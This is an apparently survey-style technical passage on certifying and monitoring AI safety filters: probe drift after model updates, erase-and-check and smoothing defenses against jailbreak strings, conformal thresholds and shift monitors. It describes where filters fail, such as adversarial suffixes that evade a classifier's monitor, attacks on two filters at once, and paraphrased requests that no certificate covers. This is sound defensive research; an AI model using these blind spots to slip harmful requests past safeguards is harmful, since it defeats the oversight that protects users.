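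A probe's scores can change a lot on prompts by new authors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four language models using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions share alarming words with harmful ones ("How can I kill a Python process?"). With each threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in another collection, OR-Bench. The linear theorems remain true for these probes, but any radius that would have guaranteed even a 50% catch rate was too small to include OR-Bench.

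### When the network underneath changes

Activations also change when developers update the underlying language model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates. They took 10,000 online comments, half toxic, and computed the final activations of each comment with two Qwen models, scaling every vector to length 1. They trained a linear classifier on 7,000 of these vectors and kept it fixed. Then they disturbed the test vectors by adding random noise, adding the same small vector to all of them, or rotating them, and scaled them back to length 1.

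The classifier began with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. At a noise level of 0.01 its AUC fell by less than 5%, but at 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Noise can move a score across the boundary and leave it at least as far from zero, so an operator who watched only the average confidence could miss the drop in AUC.

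Sahoo and colleagues' experiment shows that the classifier fails after a large random disturbance. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a change of 2%, or about 1°, but their formula adds noise of that size to every coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the total noise has a length of about 0.6 (0.02 × √896), compared with 1 for the original vector, and turns that vector by about 31°. At a noise level of 0.028, the angle is about 40°.

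Two other results are hard to explain. Adding the same small vector to every comment changes all the scores by nearly the same amount. This could ruin accuracy at a fixed threshold but should hardly affect the AUC, because the ranking barely changes, yet the team reports that the AUC collapsed under all three kinds of drift. They explain the collapse under random noise by calculating that the noise is about 0.6 times as large as a typical score. But if each class has normally distributed scores with the same spread, noise of that size would lower an AUC of 0.85 only to about 0.80. Perhaps the noise had a larger effect because the classifier rescales each feature by how much it varies between comments, which magnifies noise in features that vary little.

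The team also found that the classifier failed somewhat more badly on the instruction-tuned model than on the base model, but the instruction-tuned model was more than six times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. They caution that real updates may produce different drift and list the size of drift in production among the open questions.

Tests on real updates show much smaller losses. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of the model it was trained on: a chat version and a version trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

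A simple calculation shows why such a large rotation can do so little damage. If the two classes form equal round clouds of activations and the direction between them turns by θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept more, 88% to 98%, possibly because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights. An update also changes the network in the same way for every prompt, so the activations of similar prompts tend to move together. Random noise moves each prompt's activations separately, which makes the two classes overlap more.

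Fine-tuning can damage probes more than these results suggest. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed through twelve kinds of update to two language models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the median AUC by at most 0.006. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, lowered it by 0.037, and LoRA on a quantized model lowered it by 0.057. Probes for harmful prompts lost at least 0.05 AUC in 36% of all cases. Probes trained on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used, were the most stable, so results on that dataset may understate the risk.

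The AUC can also stay steady while a fixed threshold stops working. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Similarly, the false-alarm rate of Shire and Kim's probe rose fifteenfold after an update.

Developers can often repair a probe without new labels. Duan ran unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This restored at least half of the lost AUC, or an AUC above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair. The updated models still encoded the information about harm, but the old probe weights no longer matched its direction. Developers can also build probes that depend less on one model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*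 (2026) reports that one such design withstood quantization and fine-tuning better than standard probes.

A linear certificate can cover a model update, and the operator can measure the radius it needs by running the same prompts through both models. The average distance between each prompt's two activations is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance for those prompts. But the resulting bound is likely to be useless. If the activations have length 1 and an update rotates each one by 30°, the average distance is 0.52. If every caught prompt is 0.5 from the boundary, a worst-case shift of that size would make the classifier miss them all, so the bound is vacuous even if the actual update causes no misses.

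The operator can get a much better answer by rescoring the harmful prompts among them. Suppose the filter in the running example misses 60 of the same 3,000 harmful prompts after an update, up from 20. As long as nobody used those prompts to train or repair the filter, the exact binomial bound on its new miss rate is about 2.5%, however far the activations moved.

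## Can a filter's verdict be certified against edits to the prompt?

Developers can prove that a filter will still flag a harmful prompt after someone adds a string of up to 20 tokens to it, however deep the network is. This requires extra computation and causes some false alarms. Certificates against replaced words are much weaker, and neither kind covers a request that someone has reworded throughout.

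### Passing bounds through a network

Bound propagation starts with a range for each number in the input and calculates, layer by layer, a range for every number the network computes. If the bottom of the final score's range is above the threshold, the filter flags every input within the starting ranges. The calculated ranges always contain the true values, but they can be far too wide. Suppose a feature u lies between −1 and 1, and the network multiplies u by −u. The true result lies between −1 and 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each factor gives a range of −1 to 1.

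*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) uses linear bounds instead of plain ranges so that related quantities can partly cancel, but its bounds on products can still be loose. A transformer's attention layers set how much one word draws on another by multiplying a "query" from the first word by a "key" from the second, and both depend on the prompt. If a query value q and a key value k each lie between −1 and 1, then q − k + 1 is a valid upper bound on their product. But at q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1 and the bound is 3.

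The plane k − q + 1 is also valid, and it is exact at that point. The lower of the two planes is never more than 1 too high, but it has a crease where they meet, and tracking both planes for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write the lower of the two as a formula containing a ReLU unit, which lets them reuse existing linear bounds for ReLU networks. Their bounds were tighter on most of 1,400 verification tasks on ten transformer sentiment classifiers.

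Errors also build up with depth. Attention follows these products with exponentials, a division and more products, each with its own bounds, so the next layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traces part of the excess to bounding one operation at a time, which adds up each operation's worst case although there may be no single input that produces them all.

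Ataei also proves that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard when the query and keys can vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. An exact answer is quick to compute if the query is fixed or the edits come from a list of permitted substitutions. On every head of GPT-2 small, Ataei's bound was tighter than those from two standard bound-propagation methods, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But the bound covers the output of only one head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads across twelve layers.

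*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and Ataei differ on the source of the difficulty. *Vertex-Softmax* attributes it to softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, and computes the exact worst case of that step for given ranges of scores. Ataei attributes it to the products that generate the scores. Both could be right about part of the looseness in the bound, because giving each score a separate range ignores how the scores move together. In either case, an operator who gets a poor certificate can't tell whether the filter is fragile or the bound is loose.

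The certified regions are also poorly suited to text. Liu and colleagues let the embedding of each chosen word move by up to ε, but word embeddings have gaps between them, so a small ε doesn't cover changing even one word.

### Erasing tokens and checking again

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) get a certificate without analyzing the network. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs an ordinary filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

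Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and a user submits P + α, where α is a string of at most d tokens. Erase-and-check removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on what remains each time. Once it has removed all of α, only P remains, and the filter flags it. Erase-and-check therefore flags P + α, whatever α contains and however the user found it.

A user could also insert the string in the middle of the prompt, so a stronger procedure erases each block of up to d consecutive tokens in turn. To cover inserted tokens scattered through the prompt, it has to erase each set of up to d tokens in turn. The table shows how many versions of the prompt the filter has to check when the submitted prompt has 100 tokens.

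| What the user may have added | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens in any positions | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 tokens in any positions | 1.3 billion |

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, as a filter. Checking for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. These were harmless prompts averaging 14 tokens, so longer prompts would take far more time.

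The certified catch rate is the filter's catch rate on unedited harmful prompts, so computing it doesn't require generating any attacks. Llama 2, instructed to classify the prompts, caught 92% of 520, and DistilBERT caught 100% of 120 held-out prompts. With no misses in 120, the exact binomial bound on DistilBERT's miss rate is about 2.5%.

Each extra version checked is another chance for a false alarm. If each version of a harmless prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the filter, 21 checks would give a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 1,811 checks would give 84%. Real versions of one prompt are similar, so their errors tend to coincide. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the measured false-alarm rates were about 3% for Llama 2 and 2% for DistilBERT. Training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts probably helped, because its rate stayed at 2 in 120 when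 the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens.

However, the harmless test prompts were easy ones that ChatGPT wrote on subjects such as supply and demand or Halloween traditions. Harmless prompts closer to forbidden subjects can cause false alarms that more training would not prevent. For example, "Write a lesson on how to spot a fake news story" is the request "Write a fake news story" with one block of words inserted. If the filter flags the shorter request and the procedure erases blocks of that length, the procedure must also flag the longer one.

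Erase-and-check gets a strong certificate because it protects only the "harmful" verdict. Kumar and colleagues reason that users have no motive to make their own harmless prompts look harmful, so flagging a single version of the prompt with tokens erased can be enough to flag the whole prompt. They compared this rule with a majority vote over the same versions, which could certify against at most ten added tokens when up to 20 are erased. Their reasoning is weaker if a filter also reads text from outsiders, such as web pages, because an outsider might want to get a harmless request blocked.

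Checking only some of the shortened versions saves time but gives a much weaker guarantee. A randomized variant that checked 30% of them caught over 90% of prompts carrying one known type of attack. But it has a 30% chance of checking the version with exactly the attack text removed, so the same argument guarantees a catch rate of only about 30%, even if the filter catches every unedited harmful prompt.

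### Voting on random subsets of the prompt

Erase-and-check fails if the user replaces even one word of P, because no shortened version then equals P. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang et al., 2026) addresses replacements with a form of randomized smoothing. The system keeps k randomly chosen tokens of the prompt's N, hides the rest from the model, and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict.

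If a user changes r of the tokens, a random subset avoids all of them with probability

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

The original and edited prompts give the same result on those subsets. The table shows how quickly this overlap shrinks for a 20-token prompt.

| Tokens kept | 1 changed | 2 changed | 3 changed | 5 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 (30%) | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
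| 10 (50%) | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.016 |
| 14 (70%) | 0.30 | 0.079 | 0.018 | 0.0004 |

Let s be the share of subsets of the original prompt that the model classifies as harmful. An edit can alter the verdict only on subsets that include a changed token, so the share for the edited prompt is at least s − (1 − ρ). The majority verdict is certain to remain "harmful" if this is above one half, or

s > 1.5 − ρ.

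Cheng and colleagues derive an equivalent condition in their proof, that the margin between the two verdicts, 2s − 1, must exceed 2 − 2ρ. But their theorem and algorithm require a margin of only 1 − 2ρ, which is too small. Suppose the system keeps 10 of 20 tokens, the user changes one, and s is 60%. The margin is 0.2 and 1 − 2ρ is zero, so the verdict counts as safe under the theorem. Yet if every subset containing the changed token switches from "harmful" to "harmless", the share classified as "harmful" falls to 10%.

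The valid condition requires an overlap above 0.5, because s can't exceed 1. Keeping half or more of the tokens therefore certifies no replacements. Keeping 30% certifies one if more than 80% of the subsets look harmful, and keeping 10% of a 20-token prompt certifies at most five. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of about 14.6 tokens with 70% kept. But with the 100,000 random subsets and 99.9% confidence they used, even their own condition could certify at most seven at that setting.

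Their experimental results do not depend on the theorem. With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of one known attack on a Llama 3 model fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But valid certificates require removing most of the tokens, which makes the model less accurate. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell from 68% with 70% of the tokens kept to 34% with 10% kept. A filter might lose less accuracy, because classifying a prompt requires less of its content than answering it.

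The theorem is also worded for a benign input, whereas a filter mainly needs certificates for harmful ones. The argument holds for either majority verdict, so with the corrected condition it also covers harmful prompts that the filter flags. Developers can therefore certify known harmful prompts before deployment. In use, the filter receives only the edited prompt, but a certificate can still help. If a "harmless" verdict is certified against three token replacements, the prompt cannot have been made by replacing three tokens in a prompt that the filter flags.

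Cheng and colleagues' certificate covers only replacements, because their proof compares prompts position by position. They also want to resist insertions and deletions, but the proof doesn't cover those edits.

An operator could certify more replacements by making the vote one-sided, as erase-and-check does. If the filter flags a prompt whenever more than 5% of its subsets look harmful, the condition becomes s > 1.05 − ρ. When each subset keeps 10 of a prompt's 20 tokens and s is 99%, this certifies three replacements instead of none. But the filter would also flag any harmless prompt if more than 5% of its subsets looked harmful.

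### Certificates that assume attacks are fragile

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects a language model directly. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, collects the model's answer to each copy, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. The method relies on the observation that automatically generated attack strings often stop working when a few of their characters change.

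Robey and colleagues base their certificate on this observation, which they turn into a simplifying assumption, as they describe it. They assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. They then calculate how often random changes alter at least k of the string's characters, and how often most of the copies then block the attack.

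Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with attacks on two models with seven billion parameters each. Success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, and did not drop to zero. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes, and choose k and ε from a curve fitted to their results. For one kind of random change on Llama 2, the curve is

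success rate ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which falls below 5% at k = 6.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character attack string. If the defense changes 24 characters at random, there is a 97.8% probability that at least six of them fall in the attack string. Each copy then blocks the attack with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95 = 92.9%. With ten copies, the probability that at least half block it is 99.998%, above their 95% target.

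However, the last step assumes that every attack has at most a 5% chance of succeeding on each copy after six or more changes, while the fitted curve is an average over many attacks. If 5% of attack strings survived any change and the rest survived none, the average would still be 5%, but the defense would stop only about 95% of attacks. The data don't rule this out, since the fitted curve levels off at 1.3% instead of zero, and another curve levels off at 4.3%.

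The SmoothLLM certificate is better described as a forecast, because it covers only strings as fragile as those already tested. Erase-and-check, by comparison, covers every added string up to its length limit. Attackers who know about the SmoothLLM defense have a reason to look for sturdier strings. Robey and colleagues tried an attack adapted to their defense and found it no stronger than the original, which is encouraging but proves nothing about other attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the random copies, and they warn that their fitted curves may not carry over to other attacks and models.

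### From single prompts to a population

Averaging the certificates for individual prompts gives a certificate for a population of prompts. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of harmful prompts, erase-and-check's catch rate after a user adds up to d tokens to each prompt is at least the underlying filter's catch rate on the unedited prompts. If developers put the filter from the running example inside erase-and-check, the miss rate would stay below 0.97%, with the same 95% confidence, even if every harmful prompt had 20 extra tokens chosen to defeat the filter. Total variation and Hellinger bounds could be vacuous for the same shift.

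Averaging also works if the limit applies to the average number of edits. Of the 3,000 harmful prompts in the earlier example, 2,400 have certificates against two replaced words, 580 have none and 20 are already misses. Causing a new miss takes at least one replacement among the 580 and at least three among the 2,400. If users replace an average of 0.1 words per prompt, they can cause new misses on at most 10% of prompts, which brings the total to at most 10.7%. At an average of 0.5 words, the total is at most about 30%, because once all 580 are misses, each further miss takes at least three replacements.

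### Edits and meaning

All these certificates measure edits by counting tokens or characters, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "How do I open my account?" and "How do I open her account?" differ by one word, but only the second suggests a break-in. If the filter flags the second question and that verdict is certified against replacing any one word, the filter must also flag the first. "What would get me into the profile that woman uses?" means much the same as the second question but shares almost no words with it.

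Larger radii do not solve this problem. To cover every rewording of a twelve-word request by counting replacements, a certificate would have to allow all twelve words to change, and the filter would then have to flag every twelve-word prompt. The averaged certificate has the same gap, so complete rewordings must be treated as new traffic, all of which the filter might miss.

Experiments show the same weakness. Robey and colleagues cut the success rate of one type of automatically generated attack to below 1%, but on two of the models they tested, they only about halved the success rate of attacks that reworded the request in ordinary language. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore replaces random character changes with transformations meant to preserve meaning. In tests on three language models, this balanced robustness and ordinary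 performance better than the defenses it was compared with.

Those results do not certify the filter's verdict. Nobody knows how often a language model will paraphrase two versions of a request in the same way, so the proof lacks a value for ρ.

Another option is to build the certified region from actual paraphrases, as *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does with sets of five sentences for BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Such a region can include points between the listed sentences, but a new paraphrase may still fall outside it. An operator can check the listed sentences without a certificate by running the filter on each one.

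## What can calibration and monitoring guarantee after deployment?

Conformal calibration lets an operator choose a miss rate in advance and set a threshold that provably meets it, whatever network computes the scores. The guarantee no longer holds if the harmful prompts seen after deployment stop resembling the calibration prompts, and restoring it requires either a limit on the shift or an accurate description of it. Monitoring can show that a filter's scores have changed, but not whether the filter now makes more errors.

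### Setting a threshold by rank

Suppose an operator has 19 harmful prompts that were not used in training and wants a miss rate of at most 5%. The operator sets the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores, and the filter flags any prompt that scores at least that high. It misses a new harmful prompt only if that prompt scores lower than all 19. If all 20 prompts come from the same source, each is equally likely to score lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 20.

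If the threshold is the k-th lowest of K scores, the chance of missing a new harmful prompt is at most k/(K + 1). With 3,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the operator can use the 30th lowest score, since 30/3,001 is just under 1%. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, prove this bound with the same ranking argument, breaking ties at random. They use it to decide from a neural network's output when an optimization program can stop searching.

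The argument works for any network because it uses only the order of the scores. A bad network gets the same guarantee as a good one but causes more false alarms. If a network scores harmful and harmless prompts alike, a threshold that catches 99% of the harmful ones also flags about 99% of the harmless ones. With fewer than 19 calibration prompts, the only threshold that guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% flags everything.

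The calibration prompts and the new prompt must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. New harmful prompts in a language that the network handles badly would violate it, because they would tend to score lowest, and the filter might miss all of them. As with the binomial bound, developers must keep the calibration prompts out of training, but the guarantee still holds if harmful prompts become more or less common.

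### The average and the actual calibration set

The 1% in this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For nearly half of possible sets of 3,000 prompts, setting the threshold at the 30th lowest score gives a true miss rate above 1%. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore study a stronger guarantee, in which the error rate must meet the target for at least, say, 95% of calibration sets.

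To find such a threshold, let q be the score that exactly 1% of all harmful prompts fall below. The k-th lowest calibration score gives a miss rate above 1% only if fewer than k of the 3,000 scores fall below q. By the earlier binomial calculation, the chance that 20 or fewer do is about 3.5%, so the 21st lowest score is a safe threshold. It is also the highest safe one, because using the 22nd would raise the chance to about 5.3%.

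A filter with this threshold misses 20 of its 3,000 calibration prompts, as in the running example. The 0.97% bound therefore still holds if developers use the same prompts to set the threshold, as long as they chose the rank beforehand.

This exact calculation also needs far less data than the usual approximations. Long and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes at least 299 calibration examples with the exact method and 15,178 with a common approximation. For a 0.1% error rate, the minimums are 2,995 and about 1.5 million.

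### Two repairs for shifted prompts

If the operator knows how much more or less common each prompt has become, reweighting can restore the guarantee. The operator weights each calibration prompt by its density ratio, which is its probability in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. The operator then lowers the threshold until the missed calibration prompts and the new prompt together carry at most 1% of the total weight. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) attributes the method to Tibshirani and coauthors, whose guarantee requires ratios that are known or accurately estimated.

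The example filter missed 12 of 300 weapons prompts and 8 of 2,700 others. If weapons prompts grow from a tenth to half of the harmful traffic, each one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each other prompt gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 20 misses then have a total weight of 64 out of 3,000, or 2.1%, so the threshold is too high. A lower threshold that missed 4 weapons prompts and 5 others would be acceptable. Those misses have a total weight of 23, and a new weapons prompt adds 5, which makes 28 out of 3,005, or 0.9%.

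Uneven weights make a sample less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 1,080 here instead of 3,000. Reweighting also cannot account for a kind of prompt that is absent from the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to weight more heavily.

The other repair requires only a limit ρ on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The miss rate can rise by at most ρ, so the operator subtracts ρ from the target before calibrating. For example, if the target miss rate is 5% and the distance could be as large as 4%, the operator calibrates the threshold to a 1% miss rate. If the distance could be 5% or more, the only way to guarantee the target is to flag everything, because the filter might miss every prompt that the shift introduced, as in the contamination bounds.

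However, the distance only has to be measured between the scores of harmful prompts, which can change much less than the prompts themselves. For example, misspellings can put the old and new prompts at a distance of 1 while barely changing the scores. But measuring the distance between scores again requires harmful prompts from actual use, which the operator could use to recalibrate instead.

### Lower ranks and lower scores

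Long and colleagues compare two ways of making a threshold more cautious. Conformal calibration uses a lower-ranked score, such as the 21st lowest instead of the 30th. Wasserstein DRO keeps the rank and subtracts a fixed radius r from the score, which protects against any shift that moves each calibration score by at most r.

Guaranteeing that the population lies within the radius takes more knowledge than conformal calibration does. Long and colleagues use

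r = (1/m) · √( ln(2/β) / (2K) ),

where β is the permitted chance of failure and m is the lowest density of scores anywhere in their range. With 3,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 1 and the radius at 95% confidence is 0.025. But a filter may give very few harmful prompts a middling score. If the density falls to 0.01 somewhere, the radius is 2.5, which is larger than the whole range of scores, so the filter would have to flag everything. Tuning the radius on data instead gives up the guarantee for the true distribution.

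Both corrections can also allow for shift. Suppose a share ρ of the scores can change arbitrarily and the rest can move by at most η. With 3,000 harmful prompts, a target of 5%, 95% confidence and ρ = 1%, the simplest version of Long and colleagues' method subtracts 2.2 percentage points from the target for sampling error and 1 for the shift. The operator finds the score that 1.8% of calibration prompts fall below and lowers it by η.

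### Tests on corrupted photographs

Long and colleagues tested these methods on an image classifier, ResNet-152, with a target coverage of 90%, meaning that the method's list of possible labels should include the right one for 90% of images. Without any shift, ordinary conformal calibration on 1,000 images averaged 90.1% coverage, but only 55% of calibration sets reached the target. The exact method described above raised that figure from 55% to 90%, while the average list grew only from 1.8 to 2.0 labels.

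They then calibrated on clean photographs and tested on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. The table shows results for the mildest motion blur.

| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Median number of labels | Trials with useless lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal, lower score | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
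| DRO, lower score | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Conformal, both corrections, average guarantee | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Conformal, both corrections, stronger guarantee | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| DRO, both corrections | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

DRO often produced a useless list containing all 1,000 labels, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and subtracting a fixed amount can push the threshold past the end of that range. The equivalent for a filter is flagging every prompt. An operator could avoid this by using the score before the sigmoid, which has no upper or lower limit. DRO never gave a useless result on a task with an unlimited score, predicting where vehicles would be six seconds later.

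Every method got worse as the corruption increased. Under Gaussian noise, the average coverage of ordinary conformal calibration fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest. The conformal method with both corrections and the stronger guarantee met its target for all three corruptions at the two lowest severities, but not at high severity. At the highest severity, DRO with both corrections still reached 90% coverage for about 40% of calibration sets, but only by giving useless lists.

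The theorems give no guarantee once the shift exceeds ρ and η, so these failures do not contradict them. Long and colleagues chose ρ = 2% and η = 0.002 so that one of their methods would reach 90% average coverage at the lowest severity. An operator would have to choose these values before seeing the shift, and Long and colleagues list estimating them from data as an open problem.

### Watching the scores

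An operator who cannot predict a shift can still try to detect one. Leong tested a monitor that compares a filter's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 70% of the recent scores are, the statistic is at least 0.25.

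Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest statistic in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those values. The main test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or requests in Singlish. Leong ran 800 of these streams, covering four filters and five kinds of shift.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 694 of them (87%), it raised the alarm only after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 24 prompts for a small DeBERTa filter on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish.

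False alarms would be a problem at scale. Depending on the filter, the monitor raised false alarms on 2% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift. A service that receives a million prompts a day gets 2,000 streams of that length, so it could expect roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily unless it raised the alarm level. On a more varied mixture of harmless traffic, which included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate for the DeBERTa filter rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on that mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

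A betting test can limit the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited period. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the average score has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets cannot make money on average, and Ville's inequality implies that an operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false one. This guarantee requires knowing the true average score under normal traffic. In Leong's simulations, false alarms occurred in 0% to 0.8% of streams when the test had the true average, and in 1.0% to 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 scores.

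### Score changes and errors

Most of Leong's shifted prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so the filter's scores could rise sharply even if it was working perfectly. For example, one of the five test sets hid harmful requests inside long harmless texts, but the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts. The monitor still raised alarms, with average delays of 25 to 47 prompts. Leong describes the study as measuring changes in scores, not losses of accuracy.

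The monitor can also miss filter failures. Leong tested it on 22 harmful prompts with added strings that an attack program had optimized to make the DeBERTa filter score them as harmless. The monitor on that filter's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of them scored like ordinary harmless prompts.

Comparing the scores of two filters worked better against this attack. In a larger test, 49 attacked prompts scored below DeBERTa's threshold, and checking for disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of them. But an attacker with access to both models can target both. In a test on two closely related filters, such an attack got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had flagged before the attack.

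The monitor can also miss changes in rare harmful prompts, because even replacing all of them barely changes the distribution of scores across all traffic. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, the monitor detected four in five shifts only when that share was at least 20%. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. But on mixed harmless traffic, the test's false-alarm rate was near 100% in one run and about 7% in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

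### Reweighting after an alarm

Leong also tested whether reweighting could repair a filter's calibration after an alarm. The filter outputs "harmless", "harmful" or both, and coverage is the share of prompts for which its output includes the correct label. The target coverage was 90%. Leong estimated the density ratios for the reweighting by training a logistic classifier to tell old activations from new ones, and limited the ratios to between 0.1 and 10.

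| Filter | Coverage before shift | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, reweighted | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 54% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

Reweighting helped DeBERTa but did little for the other three filters. For those filters, the logistic classifier separated old and new activations perfectly, so every calibration prompt seemed very unlikely to occur in the new traffic. The ratios used as weights were all raised to the minimum of 0.1, and weighting every prompt equally is nearly the same as not reweighting.

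A linear classifier can separate two groups of activations even when there is no real difference between them. The activations had between 768 and 4,096 coordinates, and Leong estimated the ratios from only a few hundred prompts, so some direction could split almost any two groups. When Leong randomly divided unshifted activations from Text-Moderation into two groups, the classifier separated them with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on held-out data.

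Compressing the activations to 32 coordinates beforehand raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test whether compression also helps with paraphrases.

None of these coverage rates is guaranteed, because the ratios are estimates and Leong simplified the weighting formula. The reweighting theorem also could not have applied to these tests, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the shifted prompts were all labeled harmful, so no weighting could make the calibration prompts represent the shifted ones. Calibrating on harmful prompts would avoid this mismatch, but an operator would still have to estimate the ratios.

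### Accepting or rejecting new data

In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labeled training examples and unlabeled examples from the new distribution. It either rejects the new data or returns a model with a proven limit on its error on that distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks.

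They measure error as the root-mean-square difference between a model's output and the correct label. If the algorithm accepts, then with high probability

error on new data ≤ opt + λ + ε.

Here opt is the lowest training error that any network in the chosen class achieves, ε is a tolerance the developer sets, and λ is the lowest total error a single network can achieve on the old and new data together. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm must accept with high probability. Otherwise it may reject, even if the shift is harmless.

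The proof compares the returned model h with the network f that achieves λ. The error of h on the new data is at most the error of f there plus the typical difference between h and f. The algorithm computes a set of features from both samples and checks that their averages, squares and products are nearly equal on old and new inputs. If they are, two models that are close on the old data are also close on the new data. On the old data, h and f differ by at most the sum of their errors. The error of h on the new data is therefore at most about λ, which is the total error of f on both datasets, plus the training error of h, which is close to opt.

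This check uses no labels from the new data, so the algorithm cannot calculate λ. Suppose opt and ε are both 0.05. If some network does well on both datasets and λ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.2. But if an operator has rewritten the policy so that no network fits both the old and new labels, λ could be 0.7, and the algorithm would still accept as long as the inputs looked the same.

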